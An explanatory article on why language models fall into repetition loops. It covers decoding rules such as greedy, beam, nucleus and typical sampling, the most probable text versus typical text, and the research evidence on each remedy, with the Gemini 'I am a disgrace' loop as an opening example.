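# What the remedies for repetition in language models reveal about its causes

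## What is a repetition loop, and what could explain it?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Sometimes it gets stuck in a repetition loop, where the same word, sentence or line of reasoning recurs back to back, often until the program reaches its length limit. Researchers also speak of degeneration, a broader term that includes bland or incoherent text. Since 2019 they have tried to prevent loops by changing the rule that picks each word, penalising words already used, retraining the model, and contrasting its output with that of a weaker one. These remedies vary widely in how well they work, and most of the evidence about why loops happen comes from seeing where each one works.

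A well-known case comes from the summer of 2025. A Reddit user had left Google's Gemini model to debug a compiler inside the code editor Cursor, and came back to a log that began with cautious optimism and grew more despondent over some two dozen failed attempts. Near the end it read:

> I am a disgrace to my profession. I am a disgrace to my family.

The list went on to the species, the planet and the universe. Gemini then repeated the sentence "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, replied on 7 August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day", but he did not say what caused it. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) quoted some readers who thought the self-criticism made the chatbot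 sound more human, and one who attributed it to training on the complaints of frustrated programmers.

The despair and the repetition are separate, though, and probably have different causes. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles, rejected every answer, and scored the replies for expressed frustration. After eight turns, more than 70% of the runs with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The gap emerged during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in two other families. Soligo and colleagues ran that comparison only on open models, so it is a guess that Gemini's despair has a similar origin.

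But loops also occur in text with no emotional content. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

### How a model turns probabilities into text

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The context is the user's request plus the output so far. The network uses the context to compute a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

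In this example with invented numbers, the context is "The lyrics are in French, Spanish, Italian," and only four tokens can come next, though a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. The exponentials of the four logits are roughly 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of about 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Next token | Logit | Learned probability, as in pure sampling | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 |
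|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.625 |
| Portuguese | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| German | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Latin | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The network learns its probabilities from text that people wrote. At each position it receives the preceding tokens and assigns probabilities to the next one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If that token is "Portuguese", the loss is 1.20; if it is "Latin", the loss is 3.00. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, which amounts to maximising the log-likelihood of the human text. The network doesn't choose any tokens during this stage, because they all come from the human text.

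Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural log of the probability the model assigned to each token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A text with lower perplexity is more predictable to that model.

Producing text also requires a decoding rule, which sits outside the network and uses its probabilities to choose each token. Pure sampling draws each token at random with its learned probability, so "Spanish" comes out half the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Temperature divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, and a constant below 1 widens the gaps, as the table shows. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities.

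Beam search does not fit in the table because it compares sequences. It keeps several partial texts at once and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose the most likely token after "Spanish" has probability 0.4, and the most likely after "Portuguese" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "Spanish" and gets a product of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search with a beam of two also keeps "Portuguese" and finds a sequence with a product of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Both methods look for probable text, but beam search does so more thoroughly.

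Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping.

### Kinds of loop, and how to count them

A repetition loop can repeat a word, a phrase, a sentence or a sentence structure. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) includes several loops from a model trained on Wikipedia articles. In a single-word loop, a list of a song's languages switched between Spanish and Italian and then repeated "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese" to the end. Another loop repeated the sentence "We're going to crash." One of the larger Gemma 4 models produced a phrase loop when Lazaridis and colleagues asked for the episodes of *The Wire*, repeating the fragment "S1E6: The Detail ... no." In a structural loop, some words change but the structure stays the same. Welleck and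 colleagues give the example of a sports biography in which the player "was named to" some team on one date after another. The Gemini log contains a structural loop, with a new noun each time after "I am a disgrace to", that then turned into a sentence loop.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an exact repetition loop as some opening text followed by *n* complete copies of a unit of *L* tokens. Word, phrase and sentence loops then differ only in *L*. Structural loops do not fit because nothing in them recurs exactly. The description separates entry, which is how the first copies arise, from persistence, which is why the next token after *n* copies continues the loop. If the chance of completing one more copy is 0.5 each time, ten more copies will follow about once in a thousand cases; if it is 0.99, they will follow about nine times in ten. In practice the chance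 tends to rise with each copy, an effect known as self-reinforcement. A remedy might greatly reduce persistence without affecting entry, or the reverse.

The usual measure of repetition is the share of duplicate n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Welleck and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of different n-grams to all n-grams. For example, if words count as tokens and full stops are ignored, "We're going to crash" written three times has 12 words and 9 runs of four. Only 4 of these runs are different, because each is one of the sentence's four rotations, so the share is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. With 25 copies it rises to 0.96. On Wikipedia articles held back from training, Welleck and colleagues' model scored 0.442 under greedy decoding, while the human continuations scored 0.006.

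Structural loops can escape this measure. If a list runs "48 Volans 49 Volans 50 Volans" and so on to 88, every pair of neighbouring words contains a number that makes it unique, so the share of duplicate pairs is zero even though the list is plainly broken. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore strip the numbering first and look for four consecutive lines with the same content. Others count whole outputs. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call an output repetitive if a phrase of two or more tokens occurs at least three times in a row at its end. The percentage of duplicate n-grams and the percentage of looping outputs are different quantities that are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

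Models still loop by any of these counts. With default settings, Chen and Wang tested two small open models and found loops in 0% of outputs from Qwen3-4B and 7% from Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt called for prose. When it called for structured output such as data records, the rates were 21% and 16%. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that loops are most visible in long chats, in small models running on users' own machines, and in models compressed to lower numerical precision. Loops also make models more expensive to run. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who build models that transcribe scanned documents, found that a single looping request could nearly double the processor time needed for a whole set of requests, because the model never produces the token that ends the output.

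### Three explanations and what each predicts

Perhaps the decoding rule creates the loop. Even if the learned probabilities summarize human writing fairly, greedy decoding could still produce loops. In the table, half of all writers continue with something other than "Spanish", but greedy decoding always chooses "Spanish". If the rule is the cause, changing it without changing the network's weights should remove the loops, and pure sampling should loop about as rarely as people do. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding produced repetitive output 73.66% of the time and pure sampling 0.22%, compared with 0.28% for human text.

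This result is very clear, but it does not show that the probabilities are right. Random sampling can break a loop even when the probabilities favour it far too strongly, and the purely sampled text was often incoherent, so something was still wrong.

The alternative explanation is that the model learns to give repeated tokens a higher probability than human writing warrants. Researchers disagree about where the excess comes from. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, sorts their explanations into those that attribute it to repetition in the training text and those that attribute it to the trained network, particularly circuits that copy from the context. Either way, the excess should be measurable before the model generates anything, retraining should reduce loops even under greedy decoding, and different networks should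 loop to different degrees under the same decoding rule.

Welleck and colleagues looked for the excess directly. They gave their model passages of human text and found that its top-ranked next word had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the author actually wrote. They took this gap as evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong, but correct probabilities can also produce a gap, because picking the top-ranked word is already a small act of greedy decoding. If the probabilities in the table are exactly right, for example, the top-ranked word is a repeat every time, while the author's word is a repeat only half the time.

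Vera Zúñiga's own comparison avoids this problem by using the same decoding rule for every network. It gives each network only the last two tokens, always picks the most likely next token, and records whether the chain ends on a token that leads back to itself. This happened from 43% of random starts with Pythia-160M and 5% with GPT-Neo-125M, which is similar in size and was trained on the same collection of text. The decoding rule cannot explain that difference. However, a two-token window is very different from ordinary generation, and Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the result carries over.

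Another possible explanation is that the model prefers predictable text, meaning that it picks outputs because they make the text that follows easier to predict. The idea is appealing because training scores the network on prediction, and after eighty repetitions of "I am a disgrace" the next one is easy to predict. This differs from the claim of readers who saw despair in the Gemini log, and neither of Vera Zúñiga's two families includes it. A network can affect its output only through the probabilities it assigns, so a preference would have to be one particular reason why the learned probabilities are skewed. The network would give tokens that lead into predictable passages higher probabilities than human writing warrants. This skew should remain when the decoding rule changes, even to pure sampling. It should also appear outside loops, wherever one continuation leads to text that is easy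 to predict and another to text that is hard to predict.

The low perplexity of looping text is not evidence for such a preference, because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and so produces text with low perplexity whatever the reason for the loop. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.50 for greedy output and 12.38 for human text.

The decoding rule and the learned probabilities can both contribute to repetition. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that degeneration has no single root cause and seems to arise from an interaction between training, the network's internal workings and decoding. The table gives a simple example of how this might happen. Suppose human writers would continue with "Spanish" only 20% of the time and with "Portuguese" 60%, but the network wrongly gives "Spanish" a probability of 50%. Greedy decoding then chooses "Spanish" every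 time. Correcting the network would remove the repeat. Sampling from the faulty network would leave a 50% chance of repeating at each step, so the repetition would rarely last.

A successful remedy is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because it can interrupt the process somewhere other than where it went wrong. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of the output of one neuron in layer 10, which removed every loop on the prompts they had used to find that neuron. Yet when they tested each layer, the signal for the looping token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, where edits did not give the best results.

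## Why is the most probable text repetitive?

A language model can have no errors and still give its highest probability to bad writing. Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text, so they can produce bad writing even when the model is well trained.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The probability of a particular sequence is the product of 0.6 for every head and 0.4 for every tail. The most probable sequence, which statisticians call the mode, is therefore 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.6^100, or about 6.5 in 10^23, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any given sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, because 40 of its factors are 0.4 instead of 0.6, and (0.6/0.4)^40 is about 11 million. But there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, and together they come up about 8% of the time. Around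 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

A program that predicts this coin perfectly would give heads a probability of 0.6 at every flip. Over 100 flips, pure sampling from it produces sequences with about 60 heads, which information theorists call typical. Greedy decoding produces heads 100 times, which is a repetition loop even though the program's probabilities are exactly right.

The loop is also more predictable than a typical run of coin flips, with a perplexity of 1.67 against about 1.96. Some of the much larger perplexity gap between GPT-2's greedy output and human text could have the same harmless cause.

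### What exact search found

Finding the mode is much harder for text, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences and scored the German output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

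| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was an empty one, with the output ending immediately. This happened for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search gave decent translations largely because it failed to find the most probable ones.

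Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed much of it on the search instead (MAP decoding means looking for the mode). They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence by pure sampling. The different translations in those 1,000 draws covered on average only 7% to 9% of the total probability for German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. Like the coin, the systems spread their probability over a vast number of outputs. Depending on the language pair, between 3% and 33% of the test sentences got an empty translation at least once, and usually only once in the 1,000 draws.

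The samples also resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, whereas beam search output was usually too short. Single samples scored worse than beam search on average, but when Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar to the rest, the results were about as good as beam search overall. So the learned probabilities contained plenty of useful information that the mode did not reflect.

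They concluded that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. But if the mode is arbitrary, it is hard to see why it would be an empty translation half the time. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with them that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but also asks what makes modes bad.

### How a little noise can spoil the mode

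Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, proposed that the cause is a small amount of bad text in the training data. Suppose a task has N equally good answers, and a fraction ε of the training examples are noise, spread evenly over 10 bad answers. A perfectly trained model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. The most probable answer is a bad one once ε exceeds 1/(1 + N/10).

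For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the training data would have to be noise before the most probable output was a bad one. For a scientific abstract that someone could write in 2^100 ways, the threshold is about 8 in 10^30. If one abstract in a trillion were bad, sampling from the model would produce a bad one once in a trillion tries, but an exact search for the most probable abstract would produce one every time.

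The empty output fits this description because a sentence can be translated in many ways, but there is only one way to write nothing. The theory also explains why the most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell. Longer sentences have more acceptable translations, so the probability of each one fell even faster.

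Yoshida and colleagues then looked for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which was only about five times less likely than the empty output. When the length was sufficient, nearly all of the most probable outputs were fluent and relevant, both in translation and in a GPT-2 model that completed short stories. Stahlberg and Byrne had also found that exact search scored slightly higher than beam search when they fixed the length to that of the human translation.

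Noise is probably not the only cause. The story collection was fairly clean, but the model still gave an empty ending a probability of four or five in ten thousand. Yoshida and colleagues attributed this to an error in the model. Some kinds of noise also harm samples rather than the mode. If each word in a 100-word story had a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a typical sample would contain about ten misspellings, while the mode would contain none.

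### The likelihood trap

GPT-2's most likely output overall is probably an empty text rather than a loop. Holtzman and colleagues used beam search to continue a story about unicorns. When the search kept 32 partial texts at a time, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. A more thorough search, with 64 or more, produced nothing after the prompt.

Testing whether probable text is repetitive therefore requires comparing texts of the same length. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, did this by generating continuations of exactly 30 tokens with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities. Ratings generally rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, which Zhang and colleagues called the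 likelihood trap. Pure sampling produced texts above that point less than 0.5% of the time.

One of their prompts was about the Atlanta Falcons' start to the 2015 football season. A sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74. Another, which finished the sentence and then copied the opening of the prompt word for word, had a log-probability of −14, making it roughly 10^26 times more probable. Spread over 30 tokens, these correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 1.6, close to the values for human text and greedy output on GPT-2 Large.

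This seems to conflict with the good fixed-length modes that Yoshida and colleagues found. The results probably differ because 12 tokens leave little room for repetition, and because writing a translation or the last line of a story is much more constrained than continuing a web page. When they searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, but the non-empty modes often repeated the prompt.

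### Do people avoid stating the obvious?

Holtzman and colleagues had a different explanation for why human text is not the most probable text. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious because, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975, speakers try to be informative. Human writing rarely stays highly predictable for long before a less likely, more informative word appears. Holtzman and colleagues thought that models predicting one word at a time would have trouble capturing this, and that larger models trained the same way would probably not solve the problem.

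People may well avoid saying the obvious, but that conjecture isn't needed to explain why typical text differs from the most probable text. Typical runs of a biased coin also differ from its most probable run, and conversational rules play no part there. Moreover, if people avoid obvious remarks, a model trained on their writing should learn to give those remarks a lower probability. Predicting one token at a time doesn't prevent this, because the product of the token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts. The argument therefore has to assume that networks fail to learn this in practice.

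Some later evidence is consistent with the conjecture but does not establish it. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked the possible next tokens by their probability under Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, over about 100,000 steps of Wikipedia text. Human writers often chose tokens ranked third or lower, whereas the usual sampling rules concentrated heavily on the top two. This gap would exist even if people had no aversion to the obvious, because those rules discard unlikely tokens by design and a loop consists mostly of top-ranked tokens.

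The prediction about larger models has held up better, although size does seem to help. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, the most probable translation from a larger network was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of the standard network, but the larger one was also more carefully optimised. *LoopGuard* (2026) reports that smaller models collapsed into loops earlier and more often than larger ones. In Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, the share of starts that ended on a self-repeating token fell from 80% to 37% as Pythia models grew from 70 million to a billion parameters, but it was 5% or less in every GPT-Neo model, from 125 million to 2.7 billion. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) still found repetition in a larger current model, Qwen3.8-27B, in 2 of 10 samples on a long Chinese task, though ten samples are too few for a reliable rate.

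Fine-tuning had a larger effect on empty modes. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions with full answers. Their modes were empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts, compared with 70.7% for the original. The models are the same size and the fine-tuning also used next-token prediction, so this result counts against the idea that the training objective itself is to blame. At least for empty outputs, the training text matters a lot.

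Ding and colleagues compared two models with 8 billion parameters each, though they did not vary model size systematically. Under the three sampling rules they tried on both, 80% to 83% of neighbouring token pairs in Qwen3-8B's output were duplicates, compared with 17% to 36% for LLaMA-3-8B. Neither size nor a search for the mode can explain this difference, since the models are the same size and all three rules draw tokens at random after discarding the unlikely ones. Qwen3-8B's learned probabilities must favour repetition strongly enough that it persists despite considerable randomness.

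### Why a loop in particular?

Greedy decoding makes the coin loop because heads is the most likely result of every flip, regardless of earlier flips. In text, the most likely next token depends on the context, so always choosing it need not cause repetition. The most probable text can also be bad without being repetitive. It can be empty, and in the searches by Yoshida and colleagues it was sometimes a placeholder for missing output or a fragment of typesetting code. A loop forms only if the model gives a passage a high probability after it has already appeared.

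In Vera Zúñiga's two-token test, every Pythia model and the two larger GPT-Neo models most often ended up at the same token, a line break. The Pythia models then kept producing line breaks. The GPT-Neo models reached the line break just as readily but almost never repeated it. Choosing the most probable token led both families to the line break, but something else about the networks determined whether they got stuck there.

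An accurate language model should predict some repetition, because people reuse names, phrases and whole sentences. In a series of independent draws, such as coin flips, the length of the longest stretch that occurs twice grows only with the logarithm of the length of the series. In natural language it grows faster, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) explains.

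Uncertainty may also make repetition more likely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2024 in which Ivgi and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training text and whether the models were instruction-tuned. As uncertainty increased, the output went from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to verbatim repetition. Models seem to fall back on repetition when they have little other information to use, perhaps because the circuits that copy from the context still work without it.

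## What do nucleus and typical sampling show?

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, as a remedy in the same 2019 paper where they measured how often greedy decoding loops. Like pure sampling, it draws each token at random, but only from the more likely tokens. *LZ Penalty* (2025) lists it among the industry's standard controls, along with temperature, top-k and repetition penalties.

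The user picks a threshold *p*, usually 0.9 or a little higher. At each step the program sorts the tokens by probability and, starting from the top, keeps the smallest set *V* that satisfies

Σ P(x | context) ≥ p, where the sum runs over every token x in V.

This set is the nucleus. If the probabilities of its tokens add up to *S*, each token *x* in it gets the new probability P(*x* | context) / *S*, and every other token gets zero.

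The size of the nucleus depends on how certain the model is. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) reports that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so with *p* = 0.95 the nucleus contains only "is". After "The" at the start of a text, the distribution is so flat that the nucleus contains over ten thousand words. Top-k sampling with *k* = 40 would keep 40 tokens in both cases, which lets in dozens of poor continuations of "My name" and excludes thousands of good continuations of "The". The song-lyrics example falls in between. With *p* = 0.9, the nucleus contains "Spanish", "Portuguese" and "German", whose probabilities add up to 0.95, and excludes only "Latin".

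### Pure sampling had already removed the loops

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on GPT-2 Large. They used each rule to generate 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens from the opening words of web pages.

| Decoding rule | Repetitive passages | Perplexity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 | |
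| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 |

HUSE measures quality and diversity together. It is based on how well a classifier can distinguish generated passages from human ones, using the probability the model gives each passage and human raters' judgments of how typical it is. A score near 1 means the classifier does little better than guessing.

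Pure sampling removes repetitive loops without the help of nucleus sampling, although nucleus sampling has a reputation as a cure for repetition and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) introduces it as one. Pure sampling produced about 11 repetitive passages out of 5,000 and nucleus sampling about 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Beam search scores better than greedy decoding on this measure, largely because wider beams produce shorter texts.

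Pure sampling produced incoherent text. In the story about unicorns, the animals say "Lunch, marge". The continuation of a prompt about stranded whales describes a migration of "umidauda", which is not a word. The perplexity of text from pure sampling was nearly twice that of human text, whereas with nucleus sampling it was close to the human level. Text from nucleus sampling still confused whales with birds, but it was much easier to follow.

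The HUSE score of 0.97 is for a mixture of the truncated distribution and the model's original distribution, with a weight of 0.1 on the original. Holtzman and colleagues used this mixture because nucleus and top-k sampling had both scored almost 0 without it. Truncation rules out some tokens that human writers use, which makes human text easy to spot.

In short passages from GPT-2 Large, then, the loops depended on the decoding rule. The perplexities are also evidence against a general preference for predictable text. If the model gave extra probability to tokens that lead into predictable passages, pure sampling should produce unusually predictable text, but its output was less predictable than human text. The model could still have a weak preference, because a few very strange tokens can raise perplexity enough to hide one.

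### Why cutting the tail helps

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a small probability. An unlikely token also damages the text after it because it becomes part of the context for every later token.

Hewitt and colleagues explained why a well-trained model would have such a tail. The training loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs. Suppose a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 1% of its probability away from sensible tokens and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its loss on an ordinary token rises by only 0.01, and its loss on a token it would otherwise have ruled out is about 15 instead of infinity. This small increase protects the network from a much larger loss when it predicts someone else's text, but when it writes its own, the same 1% puts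 a nonsense token into about 87% of 200-token passages.

In their framework the model's distribution is a mixture:

P(model) = λ × P(true) + (1 − λ) × Q,

where Q is close to uniform and λ is close to 1. Statisticians call this smoothing, and truncation is an attempt to undo it. As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues took a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four and smoothed it with a uniform distribution. The text made sense until the model drew a word that it had never seen after the previous four. From then on the context was also new to it, so it had only the uniform distribution to draw from, and it went on to produce "Hawkingû McK 400 ruled restrainedcombeblow" and more of the same.

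That demonstration shows what smoothing does, but not how much of it neural networks have. If a model gives the tail too much probability overall, people should use tail tokens less often than it predicts. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, compared five open models with human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 excluded 8% of the probability on average and 8.8% of the tokens that the human writers had used. Top-k with *k* = 10 excluded 18% of the probability and 18.8% of the tokens. So the total weight of the tail is about right, although these averages could hide a 1% error like the one in the example. The larger problem is probably how the models divide that probability among the tail tokens. In most contexts a few unlikely words would be apt and thousands would be nonsense, and the models do not separate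 them well.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) described one possible reason in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The last layer of a network summarises the context as a list of numbers, about a thousand in GPT-2, and multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get some 50,000 logits. Because the list is much shorter than the set of logits, the logits cannot all vary independently, and raising one token's logit also moves others, whether or not they suit the context. If the true probabilities vary across contexts in more ways than the list allows, some error will remain however long training lasts. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

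They also proved that a cutoff can remove every impossible token. Suppose the model gives every token at least a fraction *c* of its true probability. The true probabilities of the possible tokens add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least *c* in total. That leaves at most 1 − *c* for the impossible tokens together, so any token with a probability above 1 − *c* must be possible.

The condition is very demanding, though, because a cutoff of 0.001 is justified only if the model gives every token at least 99.9% of its true probability. Cutoffs in practice are often about that size, and real models are surely less accurate. The theorem therefore explains how a cutoff could work in principle, but not why the usual ones do.

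A cutoff also cannot drop a bad token without dropping every less probable one. Finlayson and colleagues used the matrix to get around this. In their smallest example, a model has one number in its list and three tokens, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. They assume that training found the best fit the matrix allows and that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. If so, the first token's true probability could be zero but the third's could not, so their method drops the token at 0.33 and keeps the one at 0.17.

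They tested it on GPT-2 with MAUVE, an automatic score for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. When sampling was close to greedy, their method scored higher than an ordinary cutoff on all four sizes of GPT-2, with 89.6 against 87.1 on the largest. At looser settings the results were mixed. Human raters preferred their method by only 48% to 47% in a near-greedy comparison. The bottleneck seems to cause some of the errors in the tail, but these results are weak evidence that it causes most of them.

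*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) describes truncation as a trade-off between precision and recall, whatever causes the errors. Truncation raises precision because it allows fewer tokens that a person would never use, but it lowers recall because it excludes more of the tokens that people do use. The best texts came from intermediate settings.

Newer models still need truncation when something, such as a high temperature, makes their tails heavier. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, gave thirteen open models mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions at different temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The loss came from outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not from more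 wrong answers. On those of the six that La Rosa tested further, every truncation method helped at 1.3, and the best one recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. On models whose accuracy held up, no method improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0.

All of these accounts explain why a model produces too many unlikely tokens. Loops are the opposite problem, and cutting the tail can make them harder to leave. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times, so that the one about Jay-Z ended with "and media proprietor" six times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with nucleus sampling, but in only 23% with epsilon sampling, which keeps every token above a small fixed probability. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.96, a nucleus with *p* = 0.95 contains nothing else, a case of what Chen and Wang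 call a lock. Epsilon sampling would still allow an alternative with a probability of 0.01.

### How typical sampling works

Nucleus sampling never removes the most probable token, but typical sampling, which Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Locally Typical Sampling*, can remove it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of its tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token at random, as nucleus sampling does.

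In the song-lyrics example the entropy is 1.14:

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal | Distance from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| German | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.75 |
| Latin | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.85 |

With τ = 0.2, "Portuguese" reaches the threshold by itself, so the rule always picks it, even though "Spanish" is more probable. With τ = 0.9, the rule keeps "Portuguese", "Spanish" and "German", the same tokens that nucleus sampling keeps at 0.9.

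Typical sampling draws on research into human communication. Some psycholinguists think that speakers spread information fairly evenly over a sentence, because words with very low surprisal waste the listener's time and words with very high surprisal are easy to misunderstand. Meister and colleagues proposed that each word in natural text should carry about as much information as a listener would expect at that point. They suggested that highly probable text is dull because it carries little information, and that a repeated phrase carries less each time.

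If a model were perfect, pure sampling would produce typical text, just as flipping the biased coin produces runs with about 60 heads. Meister and colleagues imposed a stricter condition on every token to compensate for what the models had failed to learn.

They tested it on stories by a version of GPT-2 Large and on summaries of news articles by BART. Their measure of repetition, REP, is the share of tokens that had already appeared a short distance back, averaged over distances of 16, 32 and 128 tokens. Human stories scored 0.28. Typical sampling scored 0.30 or 0.31 depending on τ, compared with 0.35 for top-k and for nucleus sampling at 0.9. Human raters gave typical sampling 4.15 out of 5 at τ = 0.2 and 4.13 at τ = 0.95, compared with 4.12 for the human stories. On summaries, typical sampling did about as well as the other random methods, though beam search got the highest rating.

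Typical sampling was also less sensitive to its setting, τ, so it needs less tuning. Low values of *k* or *p* made the stories repetitive, while most values of τ left REP close to the human level.

### Does its success support its theory?

The sampling methods differed only slightly in repetition score (REP). Pure sampling scored 0.26 on the same stories, lower than typical sampling, and raters gave it 4.13. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 scored 0.30. REP also counts every ordinary reuse of a word such as "the", so a fall from 0.35 to 0.30 may not mean fewer loops.

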